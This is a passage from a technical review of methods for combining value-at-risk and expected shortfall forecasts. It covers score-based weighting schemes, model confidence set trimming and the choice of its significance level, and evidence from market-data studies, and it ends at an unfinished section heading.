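Taylor (2020), in *Forecast combinations for value at risk and expected shortfall*, introduced the two schemes that replaced it. In the relative score combination, the weights fall exponentially with the cumulated loss:

wᵢ = exp(−ψ·Cᵢ) / Σ exp(−ψ·Cⱼ)

VaR = Σ wᵢ·VaRᵢ and ES = Σ wᵢ·ESᵢ

The only parameter is ψ, which must not be negative. At ψ = 0 the scheme is a simple average, and as ψ grows the weight concentrates on the model with the lowest past loss. Each model's VaR and ES forecasts get the same weight, so the combined ES stays at or below the combined VaR.

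The ratio of model i's weight to model j's is exp(−ψ·(Cᵢ − Cⱼ)), which depends only on the difference between their losses. A change of units adds the same amount to every model's loss, so the weights don't change.

The next table shows the weights of three models with mean losses of −3.60, −3.58 and −3.50 over 1,000 days. Their cumulated losses are −3,600, −3,580 and −3,500.

| ψ | Mean loss −3.60 | Mean loss −3.58 | Mean loss −3.50 |
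|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.005 | 0.398 | 0.360 | 0.242 |
| 0.05 | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000 |

At ψ = 0.005 every model still has a meaningful weight, while at ψ = 0.5 the first model has nearly all the weight. Evaluating the formula directly fails at ψ = 0.5 because exp(1,800) is too large for ordinary floating-point numbers. Subtracting the lowest cumulated loss from every model's cumulated loss first avoids this and does not change the weights.

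The exponent contains the sum of the losses, not their mean, so a given ψ has a stronger effect in a longer window. With the same mean losses, ψ = 0.05 over 1,800 days gives the same weights as ψ = 0.09 over 1,000 days. Values of ψ from studies with different windows are therefore not directly comparable.

A high ψ makes the weights depend on very few days. In the first section's example, the losses of the two forecasts differed by 9.1 on the day of the −3% return. One such day changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of 1.6 at ψ = 0.05 and about 95 at ψ = 0.5. Three such days would cancel the first model's lead of 20 over the second in the table, and the weights would shift again when those days left the window.

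The asymmetric Laplace loss is a negative log-likelihood, so exp(−C) is a likelihood, apart from a constant and the small term in the mean return. When ψ = 1, the weights are therefore the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the models, starting from equal probabilities, if that likelihood is correct. This likelihood describes the tail of returns poorly, which is a good reason to estimate ψ instead of setting it to 1.

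The usual estimate of ψ minimises the combination's loss over the past window. Taylor and Wang's formula sets the weights for day t using only the losses before day t, whereas Trucíos and Taylor's version uses the losses of the whole estimation window, so each day's return is used both to set the weights and to evaluate them. The overfitting should be limited because there is only one parameter to fit, but it adds to the advantage of models that did well by chance in the window.

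The scheme also bases each weight only on the model's individual performance, regardless of how its forecasts relate to those of the other models. Adding an exact copy of a model therefore doubles that model's influence relative to the others, as it does in a simple average.

### Minimum score combination

Taylor's other scheme chooses the weights that would have given the combination itself the lowest past loss. It has one set of weights, aᵢ, for VaR and another, bᵢ, for the gap between VaR and ES:

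VaR = Σ aᵢ·VaRᵢ

ES = VaR − Σ bᵢ·(VaRᵢ − ESᵢ)

The weights in each set are nonnegative and sum to one. Each model's gap between VaR and ES is also nonnegative, so the weighted gap is too, and the combined ES cannot be above the combined VaR.

Separate weights for VaR and ES can produce an ES above the VaR, which is impossible. Suppose one model forecasts a VaR of −2% and an ES of −2.5%, and another forecasts −3% and −4%. Taking the VaR entirely from the second model and the ES entirely from the first gives a VaR of −3% and an ES of −2.5%. Applying the same weights to the VaRs and the gaps between VaR and ES gives a VaR of −3% and a gap of 0.5 percentage points, so the ES is −3.5%.

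Dimitriadis, Liu and Schnaitmann (2020), in *Encompassing Tests for Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall Multi-Step Forecasts*, report that unrestricted linear combinations regularly produce crossings, where ES lies above VaR. They tested whether one pair of VaR and ES forecasts encompasses another, meaning that the best combination of the two pairs gives the second no weight. In their simulations, tests based on combinations with weights between zero and one, or on formulas that prevent such crossings, outperformed those based on unrestricted weights. These restrictions also reduce estimation noise, which matters most at extreme risk levels.

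This example shows what the second set of weights can add. Suppose the true VaR is −2% and losses beyond it exceed it by an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 1%, so the true ES is −3%. Model P forecasts VaR correctly but makes the gap between VaR and ES much too small, while Model Q forecasts the gap correctly but its VaR is too cautious.

| Forecast | VaR | ES | Expected FZ0 loss |
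|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | −2.00% | −2.20% | −3.453 |
| Model Q | −3.00% | −4.00% | −3.377 |
| Simple average | −2.50% | −3.10% | −3.472 |
| Best common weights (73% P, 27% Q) | −2.27% | −2.69% | −3.488 |
| VaR from P, gap from Q | −2.00% | −3.00% | −3.507 |

The losses are calculated from returns in decimals. The relative score combination gives each model the same weight for VaR and for ES, so it can do no better than the fourth row. The minimum score combination can match the last row, which contains the true VaR and ES.

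Real models may complement each other in this way. In Taylor and Wang's results for the FTSE 100, simple methods such as historical simulation had higher weights for the gap than for VaR.

The drawback is the large number of weights. Each of the two sets sums to one, so M models have 2(M − 1) free weights. This gives 62 for the 32 models of Amendola and colleagues and 178 for Taylor and Wang's 90, more than the roughly 25 and 45 exceedances expected in the studies' respective windows at τ = 2.5%.

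On days without an exceedance, more optimistic forecasts have a lower FZ0 loss. In a window with no exceedances, the optimiser would therefore give the most weight to the least cautious VaR forecasts and the smallest gaps between VaR and ES. The loss penalises such forecasts only when exceedances occur, so a window with unusually few of them leads to weights that understate risk.

The optimiser may also find different weights from different starting points. This is partly because FZ0 is not convex, so the average loss can have several local minima. The loss also has a kink wherever a combined VaR equals a return. If two models make nearly identical forecasts, shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the loss, so very different weights can give almost the same loss. Amendola and colleagues run the optimiser from several starting points and keep the solution with the lowest loss.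 This multi-start procedure makes a poor local minimum less likely but does not reduce overfitting.

Taylor and Wang reduce overfitting by adding a penalty to the average loss:

average loss + κ₁·Σ aᵢ² + κ₂·Σ bᵢ²

Because the weights sum to one, each penalty is smallest when all the weights are equal. For 90 models, the sum of squares is 0.011 with equal weights and 1 when one model has all the weight. A larger κ therefore pulls the combination towards the simple average. The lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, would have no effect here, since that sum is always one.

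To choose the penalties κ₁ and κ₂, they estimate the weights on 75% of the window and compare the results on the remaining 25%. With a window of 1,800 days, the comparison covers 450 days and about 11 expected exceedances, so the choice is uncertain.

They also tried weighting the ratio ES/VaR in place of the gap:

ES = VaR · Σ bᵢ·(ESᵢ/VaRᵢ)

When the forecasts are negative, every ratio of ES to VaR is at least one, so the combined ES again stays at or below the combined VaR. If a model multiplies a volatility forecast by a fixed distribution, its ratio is the same every day. At τ = 2.5%, the ratio is 1.19 for normal returns and 1.58 for a Student t with three degrees of freedom. For such models, the weights bᵢ combine the shapes of the tails, whereas the gap between VaR and ES also depends on the level of each model's volatility forecast.

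### Removing models before estimating weights

If the training MCS reduces 32 models to eight, the minimum score combination has 14 free weights instead of 62. That is still a lot to estimate from 25 exceedances, but the optimiser has fewer ways to fit noise. It also runs faster, which is useful when the procedure repeats every day.

The relative score combination has one parameter, ψ, with or without selection, but without selection ψ also has to keep the weights of poor models low. In the three-model example, the weakest model has a weight of 24% at ψ = 0.005. Cutting this below 1% requires a ψ above 0.042, which also reduces the second model's weight to about 30%, although its mean loss is only 0.02 higher than the best model's. If selection removes the weakest model first, ψ can stay at 0.005, and the other two models have weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. Selection therefore matters most when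 ψ is small, because a large ψ already gives poor models almost no weight.

The main argument against removing models first is that a model can be inferior alone and still improve a combination. In the earlier example, model Q's expected loss is 0.076 higher than model P's. If the training MCS eliminates Q, the best remaining forecast is P's, with an expected loss of −3.453, compared with −3.507 for the two combined. The MCS tests whether models perform equally well individually, whereas an encompassing test checks whether a model adds anything to the others, which is more relevant to combining forecasts. However, Dimitriadis and colleagues developed their encompassing test mainly for comparing two forecasts at a time.

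Estimating weights after selection also uses the same losses twice. A quiet period can keep an overly optimistic model in the SSM and then give it a large weight, so the weighting error compounds the selection error. Equal weights avoid this weighting error, which is a good argument for them when the window contains few exceedances, even if some surviving models are better than others.

Changes in the SSM can also move the combined forecast. If five surviving models forecast VaRs of −2.0%, −2.1%, −2.2%, −2.3% and −2.9%, their average is −2.30%. If the last model drops out, the average becomes −2.15%, even though the other forecasts have not changed. The combined forecast would move less under a scheme that had already given that model a small weight.

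### Combining several quantiles

Storti and Wang (2021), in *Modelling uncertainty in financial tail risk*, build the ES forecast from VaR forecasts at several risk levels. The method follows from writing ES as the average of all the quantiles in the tail:

ES = (1/τ)·∫₀^τ Q(p) dp

where Q(p) is the p-quantile of the return. For τ = 2.5%, they use either three levels (0.5%, 1.5% and 2.5%) or five.

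The first step combines the VaR forecasts of eight models separately at each level. The combination is linear with an intercept, and its coefficients minimise the quantile loss over a past window. Since the quantile loss is convex and the combined VaR is linear in the coefficients, every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. Separate estimates can put the 0.5% quantile above the 1.5% quantile, so a further adjustment restores the correct order.

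In the second step, the ES forecast is

ES = w₀ + Σ wⱼ·Q(pⱼ)

where Q(pⱼ) is now the combined forecast at level pⱼ. The weights wⱼ follow a Beta function with two parameters, so this step estimates only three numbers, including the intercept w₀. They minimise the asymmetric Laplace loss. The intercept helps to correct for the part of the tail below 0.5%, which the grid leaves out.

Unlike Taylor's schemes, this method can include models that forecast only VaR, such as the original CAViaR models. It also uses information from further out in the tail, where data are scarce. Each level has nine coefficients, but Storti and Wang's windows of about 1,900 days are expected to contain only nine or ten exceedances at the 0.5% level. The ES formula also does not guarantee a result below the combined VaR, because the intercept is free and the Beta weights need not sum to one.

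### Averaging probabilities instead of quantiles

All the schemes so far average the VaR forecasts themselves. The alternative is to average the probabilities that the models assign to each possible return:

F(r) = Σ wᵢ·Fᵢ(r)

where Fᵢ(r) is model i's probability of a return at or below r. The combined VaR is the τ-quantile of F, and the combined ES is the mean of F below it.

If two models forecast normally distributed returns with mean zero and standard deviations of 1% and 2%, the two methods give different answers at τ = 2.5%.

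| Method | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the forecasts | −2.94% | −3.51% |
| Average of the probabilities | −3.30% | −4.13% |

Averaging the models' probabilities gives an ES at least as negative as the average of their ES forecasts. The worst 2.5% of the combined distribution can come mostly from the riskier model, while a simple average of the ES forecasts uses the worst 2.5% of each model's distribution. In the first section's example, each portfolio had an ES of −0.03, but the coin toss between them had an ES of −0.0325. VaR usually becomes more negative as well.

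The better method depends on why the models disagree. If one of the two models is right, and each is equally likely to be, returns will fall below the average VaR of −2.94% with probability 3.6%, not 2.5%, and only averaging the probabilities gives the correct VaR, −3.30%. But if the true standard deviation is 1.5%, and one model's estimate is too low and the other's too high, −2.94% is correct and −3.30% overstates the risk. Averaging probabilities tends to widen the forecast distribution, which Yu, Taylor and Meng describe as a significant limitation.

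The method also needs a full distribution from every model. Taylor and Wang had one for only 23 of their 90 models. For each of the others, they fitted a skewed Student t distribution to its VaR and ES forecasts. Two forecasts cannot determine the distribution's three parameters, so they chose the least skewed distribution when several fitted equally well.

Whether to average the forecasts or the probabilities matters less when the selected models are similar. With standard deviations of 1.4% and 1.6%, averaging the forecasts gives a VaR of −2.94% and averaging the probabilities gives −2.95%.

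## The significance level, the number of models kept and accuracy

The significance level α determines how many forecasts are combined. When α is near zero, the procedure removes almost no models, so the risk manager averages nearly all of them. Raising α towards one removes more models, usually until only one is left and there is nothing to combine. In Bernardi and Catania's worked example, however, 18 of the 40 models would have remained even at α = 0.999.

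### Common choices and where they come from

Most studies of tail risk take the significance level α from statistical testing. *A Semi-parametric Realized Joint Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall Regression Framework* (2018) used α = 0.10 to compare 21 models and several combinations. Taylor and Wang used 0.25 to compare their combinations. Amendola and colleagues used 0.25 in both the training and the evaluation MCS, and checked other levels in an online supplement. The usual reason for choosing 0.10 is convention, while 0.25 is chosen because a lower level would remove hardly any tail-risk models.

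Both numbers limit the probability of excluding one of the best models. This suits a researcher who wants to publish the claim that a model is inferior. When combining forecasts, however, losing one good model out of twenty hardly matters if the other nineteen are just as good. Keeping a bad model affects the combined forecast every day, and α does not limit the probability of that error.

### What another forecast adds

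Suppose k forecasts are unbiased, their errors all have variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average's error consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, all divided by k²:

(k·s² + k(k − 1)·ρ·s²)/k² = s²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The next table gives the expected squared error of the average relative to that of a single forecast.

| Forecasts in the average | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.95 |
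|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.960 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 0.953 |

With ρ = 0.5, combining five forecasts reduces the squared error by 40%, and adding another fifteen reduces it by only 7.5 percentage points more. With ρ = 0.95, no number of forecasts can reduce it by more than 5%. For any ρ, the first five forecasts provide 84% of the reduction that twenty would.

The formula also gives the increase in squared error when the procedure wrongly removes a good model, the mistake that α limits. Removing one of twenty equally good forecasts raises the squared error by 0.25% with ρ = 0.5 and by 0.01% with ρ = 0.95. Removing one of two raises it by 33% with ρ = 0.5 and by 2.6% with ρ = 0.95. A high α therefore does little harm as long as several good models survive, but the harm becomes large when only a few remain.

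### What a bad forecast costs

A bad model that the test fails to remove affects the combined forecast more when the pool is small. Suppose returns are normal, the correct 2.5% VaR is −2%, and all but one of the forecasts in the pool are correct. The table shows the average VaR and the expected number of exceedances in 250 days, which would be 6.25 with the correct VaR.

| Forecasts in the average | Bad forecast is −1% | Bad forecast is −6% |
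|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.80%, 9.7 exceedances | −2.80%, 0.8 exceedances |
| 20 | −1.95%, 7.0 exceedances | −2.20%, 3.9 exceedances |

Raising α thus has two opposite effects. It removes more of the bad models, but any that remain get more weight.

The same algebra shows when removal pays. Let one of the k forecasts have a bias b in addition to the random error that all of them have. Keeping it adds b²/k² to the squared error of the average. Dropping it leaves k − 1 forecasts, which raises the random part by s²(1 − ρ)/(k(k − 1)). Dropping the forecast is better if

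b² > s²·(1 − ρ)·k/(k − 1)

A slightly inferior forecast contributes less when the forecasts are more alike. With ρ = 0.5, the biased model should be dropped from a pool of twenty if its mean squared error is more than 53% above that of the others. With ρ = 0.95, the threshold falls to 5%.

A test with a fixed α instead removes a model when the excess loss is large compared with its standard error, which halves when the sample becomes four times as long. The break-even bias does not depend on sample length, so the same α can keep harmful models in a short sample and remove useful ones in a long one. There is therefore no reason to expect one value of α to suit every window.

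### From squared error to tail losses

These formulas hold for squared error and are only a guide for FZ0. They work best when the forecasts are close to the truth. If the VaR forecast is correct and the depth of the ES forecast is off by a fraction g of the true depth, the expected FZ0 loss exceeds its minimum by

1/(1 + g) + log(1 + g) − 1 ≈ g²/2

For small g, this is a squared error. The error is the distance between the forecast and the true ES. Nobody observes the true ES, so a forecaster cannot compute ρ directly from past data, as they could for inflation forecasts.

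Larger errors raise the expected loss more when the ES forecast is too shallow than when it is too deep. A forecast that is 20% too deep raises it by 0.016, and one that is 20% too shallow raises it by 0.027. At 50%, the increases are 0.072 and 0.307, while the squared-error approximation gives 0.125 for both. A model that badly understates risk is therefore a worse member of a pool than the approximation implies.

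### Evidence from 126 macroeconomic models

The most thorough test of different values of α comes from macroeconomics. *Forecasting with Many Models* (Samuels and Sekkel, 2013) compared the accuracy of pools for α from 1% to 99%. The journal version appeared in 2017 as *Model Confidence Sets and forecast combination*.

Samuels and Sekkel used 126 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2010 and built one model from each, an autoregression with that series as an extra predictor. The models forecast housing starts, GDP deflator inflation, and growth in GDP, industrial production and employment. Samuels and Sekkel estimated each model on 40 quarters, ran the MCS with the T-R statistic on the squared errors from a further 20 quarters, and averaged the forecasts of the models the MCS kept.

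At α = 1%, the pool was about as accurate as the average of all 126 models. For forecasts one year ahead, accuracy improved as α rose, was best between 30% and 60%, and then declined for all five variables, though the GDP deflator followed this pattern less closely than the others. Samuels and Sekkel chose 50% as their baseline, five times the conventional 10%.

They compared the MCS with a simpler rule that ranks the models by past squared error and keeps a fixed share. The best share was about 10%, or 12 to 13 models. Three models were usually too few, and keeping half lost most of the gain. They cite similar results from other researchers, who did best by discarding 80% of the models for stock returns and 95% for Norwegian inflation. They see the MCS's main advantage as its similar gains across a wide range of α, while the simpler rule worked well only within a narrow range of shares.

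The next table shows the percentage by which each rule reduced the mean squared error of one-year forecasts, compared with averaging all 126 models. The first number is for the best 10% of models and the second is for the MCS with α = 0.50, both with equal weights. The percentages are calculated from the errors that Samuels and Sekkel report.

| Variable | Whole period | Until 1984 | 1985 to mid-2007 |
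|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 16 / 33 | 23 / 59 | 10 / 14 |
| Industrial production | 15 / 14 | 19 / 19 | 12 / 7 |
| Employment | 21 / 15 | 28 / 26 | 12 / 11 |
| Housing starts | 23 / 20 | 31 / 29 | 11 / −3 |
| GDP deflator | 13 / 19 | 18 / 27 | 0 / 2 |

Over the whole period, the fixed share was more accurate for three variables and the MCS for two. Most of the gains came before 1985. In the calmer years that followed, most of what happened was unpredictable, so all the models made similar errors and choosing among them helped less. Trimming also helped in recessions, when the MCS reduced the squared error by 39% for GDP and 44% for the deflator.

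The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. One-year forecasts made in successive quarters overlap, so the period until 1984 contains only about ten separate years. When Samuels and Sekkel ran a second MCS on the final forecasts for the whole period, the average of all 126 models stayed in the set at α = 0.10 for every variable. They also chose the 50% and 10% cutoffs after seeing how each performed on these same forecasts, which makes both rules look better than they would on new data.

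After MCS trimming, weights inversely proportional to past squared error were barely more accurate than equal weights, with errors for GDP of 3.00 and 3.01. Trimming did little to improve Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by their probability given the data, and sometimes made it less accurate. For GDP, its error rose from 3.39 to 3.55. Bayesian model averaging had already given the removed models very little weight, as the relative score combination does when ψ is large.

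### When trimming helps in simulations

Samuels and Sekkel also ran 500 simulations of 50 models with one predictor each, over 150 periods. The outcome was a weighted sum of the predictors plus noise, and the weights followed one of five patterns. The predictors were either independent or driven by three common factors. The next table shows the squared error after trimming as a fraction of the error without trimming, when the predictors together explain half of the outcome's variance.

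| Weights of the 50 predictors | Independent, best 10% | Independent, MCS | Common factors, best 10% | Common factors, MCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Slow, steady decline | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Ten equal, forty zero | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Exponential decline | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

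Trimming is most useful when a few models are far better than the rest. With independent predictors and an exponential decline, the first predictor alone explains 43% of the outcome's variance, so the test finds it easily. Trimming did little in the third row, although forty of the fifty independent predictors were useless. Each of the ten useful ones explains only 5% of the variance, so it is hard to distinguish from a useless one.

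When the predictors shared common factors, trimming helped even if all the weights were equal. This is probably because a predictor that follows the factors closely also carries information about the other predictors, so some individual models were better than others.

A milder rule that kept the best half never reduced the error by more than 8%. Samuels and Sekkel conclude that the MCS beat the fixed share when the predictors were independent, but their tables support this only for the exponential decline. Across all twenty settings, including those in which the predictors explain a quarter of the variance, keeping the best 10% gave a lower error than the MCS in 18, a higher error in one and the same error in one. However, Samuels and Sekkel tried the MCS only at α = 0.50, and another α might have done better.

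### Does a high α suit tail risk?

Samuels and Sekkel's α of 50% does not carry over directly. For one-year forecasts, their bootstrap drew blocks averaging six quarters from a training window of 20 quarters, so each resample contained only three or four blocks. P-values from so little data are rough, so the 50% is better understood as a setting that happened to work than as an error rate.

The general argument for a higher α still applies. In Bauer's simulation of ten models, with τ = 2.5% and 1,000 days, the procedure removed only 1.6 models on average, even at α = 0.25. A pool selected at α = 0.10 would be even closer to the average of all the candidate models. If many candidates are weak, a risk manager who wants selection to make a difference needs a higher α or a longer sample.

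Raising α improves the pool only if the procedure removes the worst models first. In Bauer's simulations at τ = 2.5%, it usually did so with 1,000 days of data. At τ = 1%, it removed the correct model more often than it removed models that understate risk, so a higher α would concentrate the pool on those models. The case for a value such as 0.50 is therefore reasonable at τ = 2.5% with several years of data, but poor at τ = 1%.

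The effect of α also depends on the candidate models. Many collections of tail-risk models contain a large group of similar, fairly good models and a few that are clearly worse. A low α is enough to remove the worse models, and a moderately higher α may not change the selection. Aykour's (2023) bachelor's thesis, *Enhancing Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall Forecast Combinations*, found this with five models on five stock and commodity indices. At τ = 1%, the Model Confidence Set kept the same models with α = 0.10 as with α = 0.25 on every index. Both levels removed historical simulation and a model based on expectiles (a relative of quantiles) each time.

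The number of models kept at a given α also depends on the loss function. Amendola and colleagues kept far fewer models at the same α when they used the recency-weighted loss. Comparing schemes at equal α therefore mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of the pool's size.

A risk manager could choose α by its past performance, as Samuels and Sekkel did, but using only data from before each forecast. This would add little computation, because one run covers every α. The difficulty is again the small number of exceedances, since a comparison over 1,000 days at τ = 2.5% would depend on about 25 of them. Neighbouring values of α also often keep nearly the same models, so the comparison might rule out an extreme value but could hardly separate 0.25 from 0.40.

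### Ninety methods or six

Taylor and Wang varied the size of the pool directly, without using a significance test to select it. They forecast VaR and ES at τ = 2.5% for the main stock indices of Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong, Japan and the United States, and evaluated the combinations on 1,800 days ending in May 2022. The full pool had 90 methods, of which 54 were GARCH models and the rest were CAViaR models, expectile models and simple methods such as historical simulation.

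They chose three smaller pools by hand, looking for methods that were both accurate and different from one another:

- The pool of 27 contained the main types, with and without intraday data.
- For the pool of 14, they dropped GARCH models with normal shocks, which were similar to the versions with skewed Student t shocks but less accurate. They also dropped models based on the daily price range, because realised variance measures the same thing.
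- The pool of six consisted of 250-day historical simulation, an exponentially weighted volatility forecast, a plain GARCH model, a GARCH model with realised variance and an extra effect of falls, a CAViaR model, and an expectile model with realised volatility.

The next table gives each combination's skill score, which is its percentage improvement over 250-day historical simulation, averaged over five loss functions and the six indices. The first number in each cell is for estimation windows of 1,800 days and the second is for windows of 900 days.

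| Method | 90 models | 27 models | 14 models | 6 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model with the lowest past loss | 13.5 / 14.9 | 13.7 / 16.1 | 14.3 / 16.8 | 14.5 / 17.1 |
| Simple average | 14.1 / 15.0 | 13.8 / 15.5 | 14.0 / 15.7 | 13.6 / 15.2 |
| Symmetric trimmed mean | 14.0 / 15.1 | 13.8 / 15.7 | 14.0 / 15.8 | 13.8 / 15.8 |
| Trimmed mean without the least cautious forecasts | 14.3 / 15.1 | 14.3 / 15.6 | 14.3 / 15.4 | 14.1 / 15.3 |
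| Average of probabilities | 14.4 / 16.0 | 14.1 / 15.5 | 14.2 / 15.4 | 13.8 / 15.4 |
| Relative score combination | 14.4 / 15.7 | 14.3 / 16.7 | 14.6 / 16.9 | 14.7 / 17.4 |
| Minimum score combination | 14.5 / 15.7 | 14.6 / 16.2 | 14.9 / 16.4 | 14.9 / 17.3 |

The first two rows correspond roughly to the two ends of the range of α. Averaging all the models beat picking the single best past performer when there were 90 models, but with six, picking one was better by 0.9 points with the long window and 1.9 with the short one. The best past record among 90 models is more likely to be the result of luck than the best among six. In the pool of six, historical simulation and the exponentially weighted forecast together make up a third of the simple average, so their errors affect the average much more than in the large pool.

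The benefit of the small pool depends on the weights. The relative and minimum score combinations improved as the pool shrank to six, because they could use information from the weaker methods without giving them equal weight. With 1,800-day windows, the simple average did slightly worse with six methods than with 90. Taylor and Wang's best results came from a small, varied pool with weights based on past losses.

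Shorter windows improved every combination at every pool size. With 1,800 days, the minimum score combination did better than the relative score combination. With 900 days, the relative score combination, which has a single parameter, did equally well for the full pool and better for the three smaller pools.

Trimming the same number of forecasts from both ends made almost no difference to the full pool. Dropping only the least cautious forecasts helped with 1,800-day windows, which suggests that the pool as a whole understated risk, although the training MCS can make the pool lean towards overstating it when exceedances are few. The gain nearly disappeared with 900-day windows, and in the pool of 14 this rule did worse than the simple average. A more flexible version with separate cutoffs for VaR and ES scored only 13.8 for the full pool with the long window, even though it includes the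 other versions as special cases.

These results are limited evidence about the effect of pool size. Taylor and Wang tried one pool of each size and chose its members by judgment, so the effect of having fewer models is mixed with the effect of which models they chose. Random pools of six would separate the two. The differences are also small. For the full pool, an evaluation MCS at α = 0.25 with the asymmetric Laplace loss kept the relative score combination on all six indices, the simple average on five and the single best past performer on only two. The percentages have no absolute meaning because the size of the asymmetric Laplace loss depends on the units of the returns.

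### Accurate but alike

Taylor and Wang chose their six methods for accuracy and diversity. The MCS selects models only on accuracy, so many of the models it keeps can be nearly identical.

Suppose the Model Confidence Set keeps nine GARCH variants and one CAViaR model. All their errors have the same variance, the GARCH variants' errors have a correlation of 0.99 with one another, and the CAViaR model's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each of theirs. The squared error of the ten-model average is 90% of a single model's, but averaging the CAViaR model with only one GARCH variant reduces it to 75%. The other eight variants are equally accurate, but including them makes the average worse because it lowers the CAViaR model's weight from 1/2 to 1/10. Averaging the GARCH variants first, and then averaging the result with the CAViaR forecast, avoids this problem without discarding any models.

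Similarity affects the test indirectly, because small differences in accuracy are easier to detect between models with correlated losses. A model whose losses differ from the others' is harder to remove. Model C in the second section's example survived despite having the highest average loss, whereas a rule that keeps a fixed share of models would have removed it first. This helps the pool, since a slightly inferior near-copy contributes almost nothing while a different model may be useful. But the test gives no basis for removing either of two equally accurate near-copies, which is the case where the effect is most needed.

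The opposite mistake is to remove a model that does badly alone but offsets the others' errors. This may have happened twice in Aykour's results at τ = 1%. On the FTSE 100, the MCS kept two of the five models, and the skill score of the simple average fell from 15.2 with all five to 14.4. On the Nikkei, it kept three, and the score fell from 14.2 to 13.5. In both cases, the original five included the expectile model, which on its own was far worse than historical simulation.

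Aykour selected the models on the same 2,000 days used to evaluate the combinations, and acknowledges that this may have favoured the trimmed pools. The two cases where trimming reduced accuracy are therefore stronger evidence, since they occurred even with the benefit of hindsight. Averaged over the five indices, trimming raised the simple average's score from 14.4 to 15.7, but most of the increase came from the S&P 500, where only one model survived, and from the commodity index. The relative score combination's score fell from 15.8 to 15.2, which fits Taylor and Wang's results that loss-based weights can benefit from methods that would make a simple average less accurate.

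## What the tests on market data show

Aykour's comparison covered only five models. Larger studies on market data give a better idea of what selection contributes.

### First uses on covariance matrices

Researchers first combined models chosen by the Model Confidence Set to forecast volatility. Amendola and Storti (2014), in *A Thick Modeling Approach to Multivariate Volatility Prediction*, did this for a portfolio of 50 New York stocks, selecting the models over a moving window. Combinations were more accurate than the individual models except in periods of extreme volatility. Restricting the combination to the selected models did not significantly reduce its accuracy.

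Amendola, Braione and colleagues (2020) reported a clearer success in *A Model Confidence Set approach to the combination of multivariate volatility forecasts*. They forecast covariance matrices, which contain the variance of each asset in a portfolio and the covariance of each pair. The combination of selected models beat every individual model and three competing methods under all the settings they used for the test and the portfolio.

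This is only indirect evidence for VaR and ES, because every day's returns contain information about the covariance matrix, while tail losses depend mainly on a few exceedances.

### VaR forecasts for European industries

Bernardi, Catania and Petrella (2014), in *Are news important to predict large losses?*, applied the procedure to VaR forecasts at τ = 1% and 0.1%. They used five-minute returns on 19 industry sectors of the STOXX Europe 600 index, from August 2012 to February 2013. Their 27 models combined three GARCH equations with three return distributions and three treatments of news. The models either left out news, included trading volume and the number of words in headlines, or included counts of words associated with rising, falling or volatile prices.

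At τ = 1%, the number of models that survived ranged from one to 24 across sectors, with a median of five. At τ = 0.1%, the median rose to 17, even though Bernardi and colleagues conclude that fewer models can predict the more extreme losses. A likely explanation for the increase is a lack of data, since their exceedance ratios imply about 43 expected exceedances per sector at τ = 1% and only four at τ = 0.1%.

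They then compared two ways of combining the surviving models, a simple average and a weighted average whose weights change after every return. Each new weight is a mixture of the old weight and a score based on the latest quantile loss. They judged both methods by how far returns fell below the VaR on days with an exceedance. The largest gap was often about half as large with the changing weights as with the simple average.

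The figures for the simple average cannot be right. On any given day, the shortfall of an average VaR is the average of its members' shortfalls, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. For makers of non-durable consumer goods at τ = 1%, no individual model had a shortfall above 0.33 percentage points, but the reported maximum for their average is 0.774. The same contradiction appears in all 13 sectors with a result at this risk level. The reported advantage of the changing weights is therefore unreliable.

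Three other problems would remain even with correct figures:

- The size of the shortfall is not a strictly consistent loss. A forecaster could reduce it to zero by predicting an enormous loss every day.
- The researchers selected the models and tuned the weights on the same returns used for the comparison.
- The printed formula gives more weight to models with higher losses. This is probably a missing minus sign.

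The only comparison of the selected pool with the full one is a graph. When both pools used changing weights, the selected pool gave more cautious VaR forecasts, especially during sharp falls. It is unclear whether the extra caution made the forecasts more accurate. The journal version is *Are news important to predict the Value-at-Risk?* (Bernardi, Catania and Petrella, 2017).

### Less disagreement among 180 models

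Fritzsch, Timphus and Weiß (2021), in *Marginals versus Copulas*, used the procedure to reduce the disagreement between forecasts. Each of their 180 models describes the individual assets with one of 20 GARCH specifications and links them with one of nine dependence models. Most of the dependence models are copulas, functions that combine separate distributions into a joint one. The portfolio consisted of ten indices of stocks, bonds, commodities and real estate, and the forecasts covered late 2004 to 2018.

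For each day, they measured the average distance between the models' forecasts and the mean forecast. They first removed models that failed a backtest, which left an average of 174 models for VaR at τ = 1% and 121 for ES at τ = 2.5%. They then ran the MCS at α = 0.15 on the last 500 days. The next table shows this distance as a percentage of the portfolio's value.

| Forecast | After backtests | After the MCS | Further models removed |
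|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, τ = 1% | 0.165% | 0.127% | 21% |
| ES, τ = 2.5% | 0.092% | 0.089% | 8% |

For a portfolio of $100,000 held for ten days, the VaR disagreement fell from $522 to about $400. The reduction was 8% before the financial crisis, 25% in 2008 and 2009, and 27% afterwards.

Removing models at random from such a large set would leave the average disagreement almost unchanged, so the procedure must have removed VaR forecasts that were unusually far from the rest. But Fritzsch and colleagues did not test whether the remaining forecasts were more accurate. Forecasts from models that all understate risk would also be close together. In Bauer's simulated samples of 500 days at τ = 1%, the procedure removed the correct model more often than it removed models whose tails were too thin.

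The effect on ES is small partly because the backtest had already removed a third of the models, using a criterion closely related to the loss function in the MCS. A bank that screens its models with such a backtest may therefore gain little from also running the MCS.

### Nine stock indices from 2013 to 2022

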